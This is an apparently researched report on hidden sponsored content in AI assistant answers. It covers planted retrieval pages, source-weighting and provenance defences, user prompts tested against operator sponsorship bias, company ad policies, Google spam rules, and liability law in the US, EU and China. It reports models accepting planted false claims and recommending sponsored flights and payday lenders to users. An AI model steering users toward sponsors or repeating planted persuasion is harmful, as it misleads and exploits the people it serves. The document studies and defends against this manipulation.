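Warnings about shared sources can also weaken evidence that really is independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites work in which such statements reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This loss of influence for honest sources was small, enough to lower a belief from 50% to between 47% and 49%.

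Metales and colleagues do not solve the problem of sources that coordinate without copying each other. A manufacturer that paid five writers to test the jug separately and praise it whatever they found would still get five votes.

### Weighting sources by type

Another defence gives more weight to some kinds of publisher than to others. FORGE's version, which put editorial sites first, helped only a little. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a numerical version on 120 health documents:

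score = similarity to the question × reliability weight

They set the weights by hand, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. Across ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted, misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

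Even that small improvement depended on the planted documents being accurately labeled as machine-written or user-written. Documents whose labels falsely gave them a higher status were harder to demote.

Weighting pages by source puts small publishers at a disadvantage. If an honest jug maker's page matches the question perfectly but comes from an unknown source, its similarity of 1 is multiplied by a source weight of 0.35, for a score of 0.35. An established newspaper's page, with a weight of 0.75, needs a similarity of only 0.47 to score slightly more. A rival could buy an article in the newspaper and outrank the honest maker with a much less relevant text. The weights also penalize publishers who disclose that a machine wrote a page, because such a page gets 0.30, less than a page of unknown origin.

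Martinez describes a different approach, GRADA, which compares the retrieved documents with one another and reorders them. It reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy. A true but selective page may be harder to catch this way, since every fact it mentions can match the other pages. Martinez also recommends checking how often a defence wrongly penalizes each type of publisher. None of these tests seems to have reported this error rate for small businesses.

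### Keeping the source in the answer

An assistant could tell the user that the 97% figure comes from the manufacturer, but only if that information survives each step between the original page and the answer. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) proposes that platforms keep a record linking each piece of an answer to its sources. The record is designed for advertisements that the platform itself inserts, where the platform knows who paid. For a planted page, the record would identify the page but not its sponsor.

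Telling a model where a claim comes from can change how it judges the claim. In another test, Metales and colleagues added a table to the three identical reports, listing each report's outlet and original source, but didn't tell the models what to do with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims fell from 76% to 1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 100% to 49%. Phi4's barely changed, from 90% to 88%. The researchers supplied the table, but a real assistant would have to work out the origin itself.

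An assistant can sometimes tell the user about a source's commercial interest. It can say that a page is on the manufacturer's website, or repeat a page's disclosure that it earns a commission. For the unlabelled Velmar entry, the most the assistant could honestly say is that the page names neither its author nor the laboratory's client, and that it found no independent confirmation. A buyer would still find this more useful than the figure alone.

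### What users can ask for

Users can reduce one kind of commercial bias with a single sentence. In the flight-booking test by Maier and colleagues, where the operator's instructions hinted at sponsorship, the researchers also added one of four short requests to the user's question and counted how often the models recommended the sponsored flight:

| The user's added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
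|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Compare all flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest suitable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Choose the cheapest suitable flight and leave sponsorship out of it | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The title of the study *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's role. The most successful request also told the model to choose the cheapest suitable flight, and the sponsored flight was never the cheapest. On the open models, asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well. The experiment doesn't show what effect a table would have on its own.

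The user's request reduced recommendations of the sponsored flight more than a change to the operator's instructions did. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials, down from 45%. It never recommended that flight when the user asked for a table and the cheapest flight.

The bias in this experiment came from the operator, and the prices given to the model were correct. With a planted page, the slant is in the facts the assistant finds, and a table can contain only those facts. A table might still help, though nobody seems to have tested this. If a user asked for lead removal, nitrate removal and yearly running cost, the Velmar's row would have two empty cells, which could prompt another search.

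Some people also can't compare offers. When the operator's instructions promoted payday lenders, the two OpenAI models mentioned one to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues didn't test the added requests in these trials, and think only safety training would help.

### What the companies promise

The main assistant companies promise to keep paid advertising out of their answers. According to Qiu and Mei's comparison, OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT appear below the response with a clear label and don't influence it. Google may place ads above, below or, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Anthropic says that Claude will have no sponsored links or unrequested product placements and that advertisers won't influence its responses.

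These promises cover money that the companies receive. If the Velmar's manufacturer pays a writer and the assistant finds the writer's page through a search, OpenAI can truthfully say that no ad it sold affected the answer. Anthropic's promise, taken literally, is broader, because the manufacturer is an advertiser and the page it paid for would have influenced Claude. But Anthropic can't check who paid for every page Claude reads.

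The companies' rules don't stop their models from repeating covert persuasion. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed models to take an objective point of view by default and to treat text from web pages as information, not as instructions they must follow. Anthropic's constitution treats instructions in search results the same way. A model can follow all of these rules and still repeat the Velmar entry, because the entry contains no instructions and the model adds no opinion of its own.

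### Google's spam rules

Google can lower a page in its search results or remove it, which also makes the page less likely to appear in the AI answers. Its site reputation policy comes closest to covering planted articles. The policy applies when an outsider publishes on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking.

Google may manually penalize the article for people searching from outside the European Economic Area (EEA). It applies no such penalty within the EEA, but may rank that part of the site separately from the rest. Paid articles about the Velmar in a business newspaper could therefore disappear from search results in Chicago but remain in Paris, without the newspaper's ranking advantage.

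The policy exempts press-release services and advertorials meant to reach the publication's own readers. A sponsor can easily claim that purpose, so reviewers have to infer the real one. They look at factors such as whether the article matches the rest of the site, names an author or has copies elsewhere. Google says no single factor is decisive.

An assistant could use the "sponsored" tags that Google accepts on paid links as evidence of payment. But a site can also comply by using the more general "nofollow" tag, which doesn't show that anyone paid, and a reference entry without links needs neither tag.

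Google's AI answers already seem to discount some self-promotion. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test of 100 questions about business software, run by the search consultant Lily Ray. Among the AI answers that cited a page on which a brand had ranked itself first, 83% didn't recommend that brand. The test doesn't show that Google's spam rules were the cause, because the model may recommend better-known products more often. Ray also has a commercial interest in the subject, since she works with companies that Google has penalized.

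### Who is liable?

No court seems to have decided who is liable when an assistant repeats an unlabelled advertisement that it didn't place. The existing rules are fairly clear about the sponsor's liability but much less clear about the assistant operator's.

In the United States, a general ban on deceptive business practices covers disguised advertising. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015), an advertisement is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source in a way that is likely to affect their decisions. The FTC considers the advertisement's overall impression, including how closely its style resembles the surrounding editorial content, so the Velmar entry's neutral prose would count against the manufacturer. The accuracy of the 97% figure would be no defence, because the deception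 concerns the entry's source.

The FTC's guide to native advertising, from the same year, says everyone who helps create or present such an ad shares responsibility for it, including advertising agencies and operators of affiliate networks. It also says disclosures should stay with an ad when it appears elsewhere, for example in unpaid search results. That makes the sponsor partly responsible for writing a label that remains after text extraction.

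An assistant's operator that took no money and didn't know about the sponsor doesn't fit this description well. The FTC could still act if the operator made false promises about its own answers. In private lawsuits, an operator might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Courts haven't settled whether that protection covers sentences a model writes from such content.

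The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans, in all circumstances, using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make that clear. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that payment can include things of value other than money, such as the right to use photographs. The directive also bans falsely giving the impression of not acting as a business, which could cover a manufacturer that publishes the entry itself on an anonymous site.

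The directive also requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking. That rule covers payments to the search provider, so it wouldn't apply to a fee paid to an outside writer or optimization firm. The manufacturer and anyone acting on its behalf would be liable for the hidden advertisement. An assistant's operator has its own duty not to mislead users, but holding it responsible for a payment it couldn't have known about would require a broad reading of these rules.

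The EU has a separate regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label, name its sponsor and link to details such as the amount paid. The regulation covers messages by or for political actors, and other messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law. It exempts online intermediaries that receive nothing for handling the particular message. An assistant that repeats a planted political page for free would probably be exempt, if it counts as an intermediary at all. A page that only improves a foreign government's image might fall outside the regulation.

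China's internet advertising rules, in force since May 2023, are more specific about covert promotion. Anyone who presents a promotion as general knowledge, personal experience or a product review, and attaches a shopping link or another way to buy, must clearly mark it as an advertisement. The Velmar entry has no link, so only the broader requirement that advertisements be recognizable would apply to it.

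Chinese advertising law also requires online services to stop illegal advertisements that they know about or should know about. This is the clearest basis in these rules for holding an operator liable. For example, after state television exposed a fictitious wristband in March 2026, a company whose chatbot still recommended it could hardly claim not to know the product was fake. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but these labels don't show who paid for the content.

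### Labels on the answer itself

Wen and colleagues propose that assistants label answers shaped by commercial interests, instead of relying on users to open the sources. The label would appear only when a source in the model's context, or one that supports a key claim, has a clear sign of commercial interest, such as a commission link or a sponsorship tag. They also want lawmakers to extend rules like the FTC's to AI answers.

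The assistant often can't know who paid. Wen and colleagues accept this objection and would rather miss some cases than label honest pages by mistake. But this means an honest reviewer who discloses a commission triggers the label while the unlabelled Velmar entry doesn't, which gives sponsors one more reason to hide. Users may also assume that an answer without a label is free of commercial influence. The assistant could avoid encouraging this assumption by describing only what it found, for example that two of its five sources earn commission.

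People could also learn to ignore labels if they see too many. In the GetCited audit of best-product answers, 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed commercial ties. If an answer cites seven pages and each has that chance independently, the probability that at least one discloses a tie is 1 − 0.746^7, or about 87%. Users would learn very little from a label that appeared on nearly every shopping answer. If the assistant checked only the two pages behind its main claims, the probability would be 1 − 0.746^2, or about 44%.

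Labels may also make people distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues suggest adding a short note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim false, and running experiments to find out which wording helps people judge the answer correctly. Critics of answer-level labels would rather have platforms fight manipulation through their rankings. But a ranking system also has to identify the hidden sponsor, and the same information is missing.

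Another of their proposals could do more about omissions. A user could open a panel next to each answer that explains why the assistant chose its sources, and switch to evidence from a separately constructed search. For the Velmar, the second search might find the consumer group's ranking. The panel would help even if nobody discovered who paid for the first page.

Regulators and researchers can check some of this from outside by asking assistants the same questions on a fixed schedule and recording the sources. Wen and colleagues estimate that asking 10,000 questions would cost about $73 with Gemini 3 Flash, and 30,000 about $975 with GPT-5.4. Such an audit can show that a brand suddenly appears in many answers, but not whether the brand paid to appear there.

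### Four tests for a true but selective page

Martinez's four tests for honest optimization cover accuracy, evidence, hidden commands and disclosure, and a page must pass all of them. Disclosure is the only test the Velmar entry clearly fails. Whether it passes the accuracy test depends on what an evaluator compares it with, because Martinez wrote the tests for rewrites. If the manufacturer's brochure never mentioned nitrate, an optimizer could turn it into a reference entry without changing its meaning. An evaluator would need the laboratory report to see that the manufacturer had already left nitrate out.

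The disclosure test also forbids fabricated criticism of competitors. The entry doesn't mention any competitors, so leaving out the cheaper jugs counts as fair treatment under the test.

If the manufacturer adds the line "Published by the maker of the Velmar", the entry now passes all four tests on a lenient reading of the accuracy test, although it is as one-sided as before. That is reasonable if people read the page themselves, since they know that a seller will praise its own product. But if an assistant drops the line, its user gets the same selective account with no warning.
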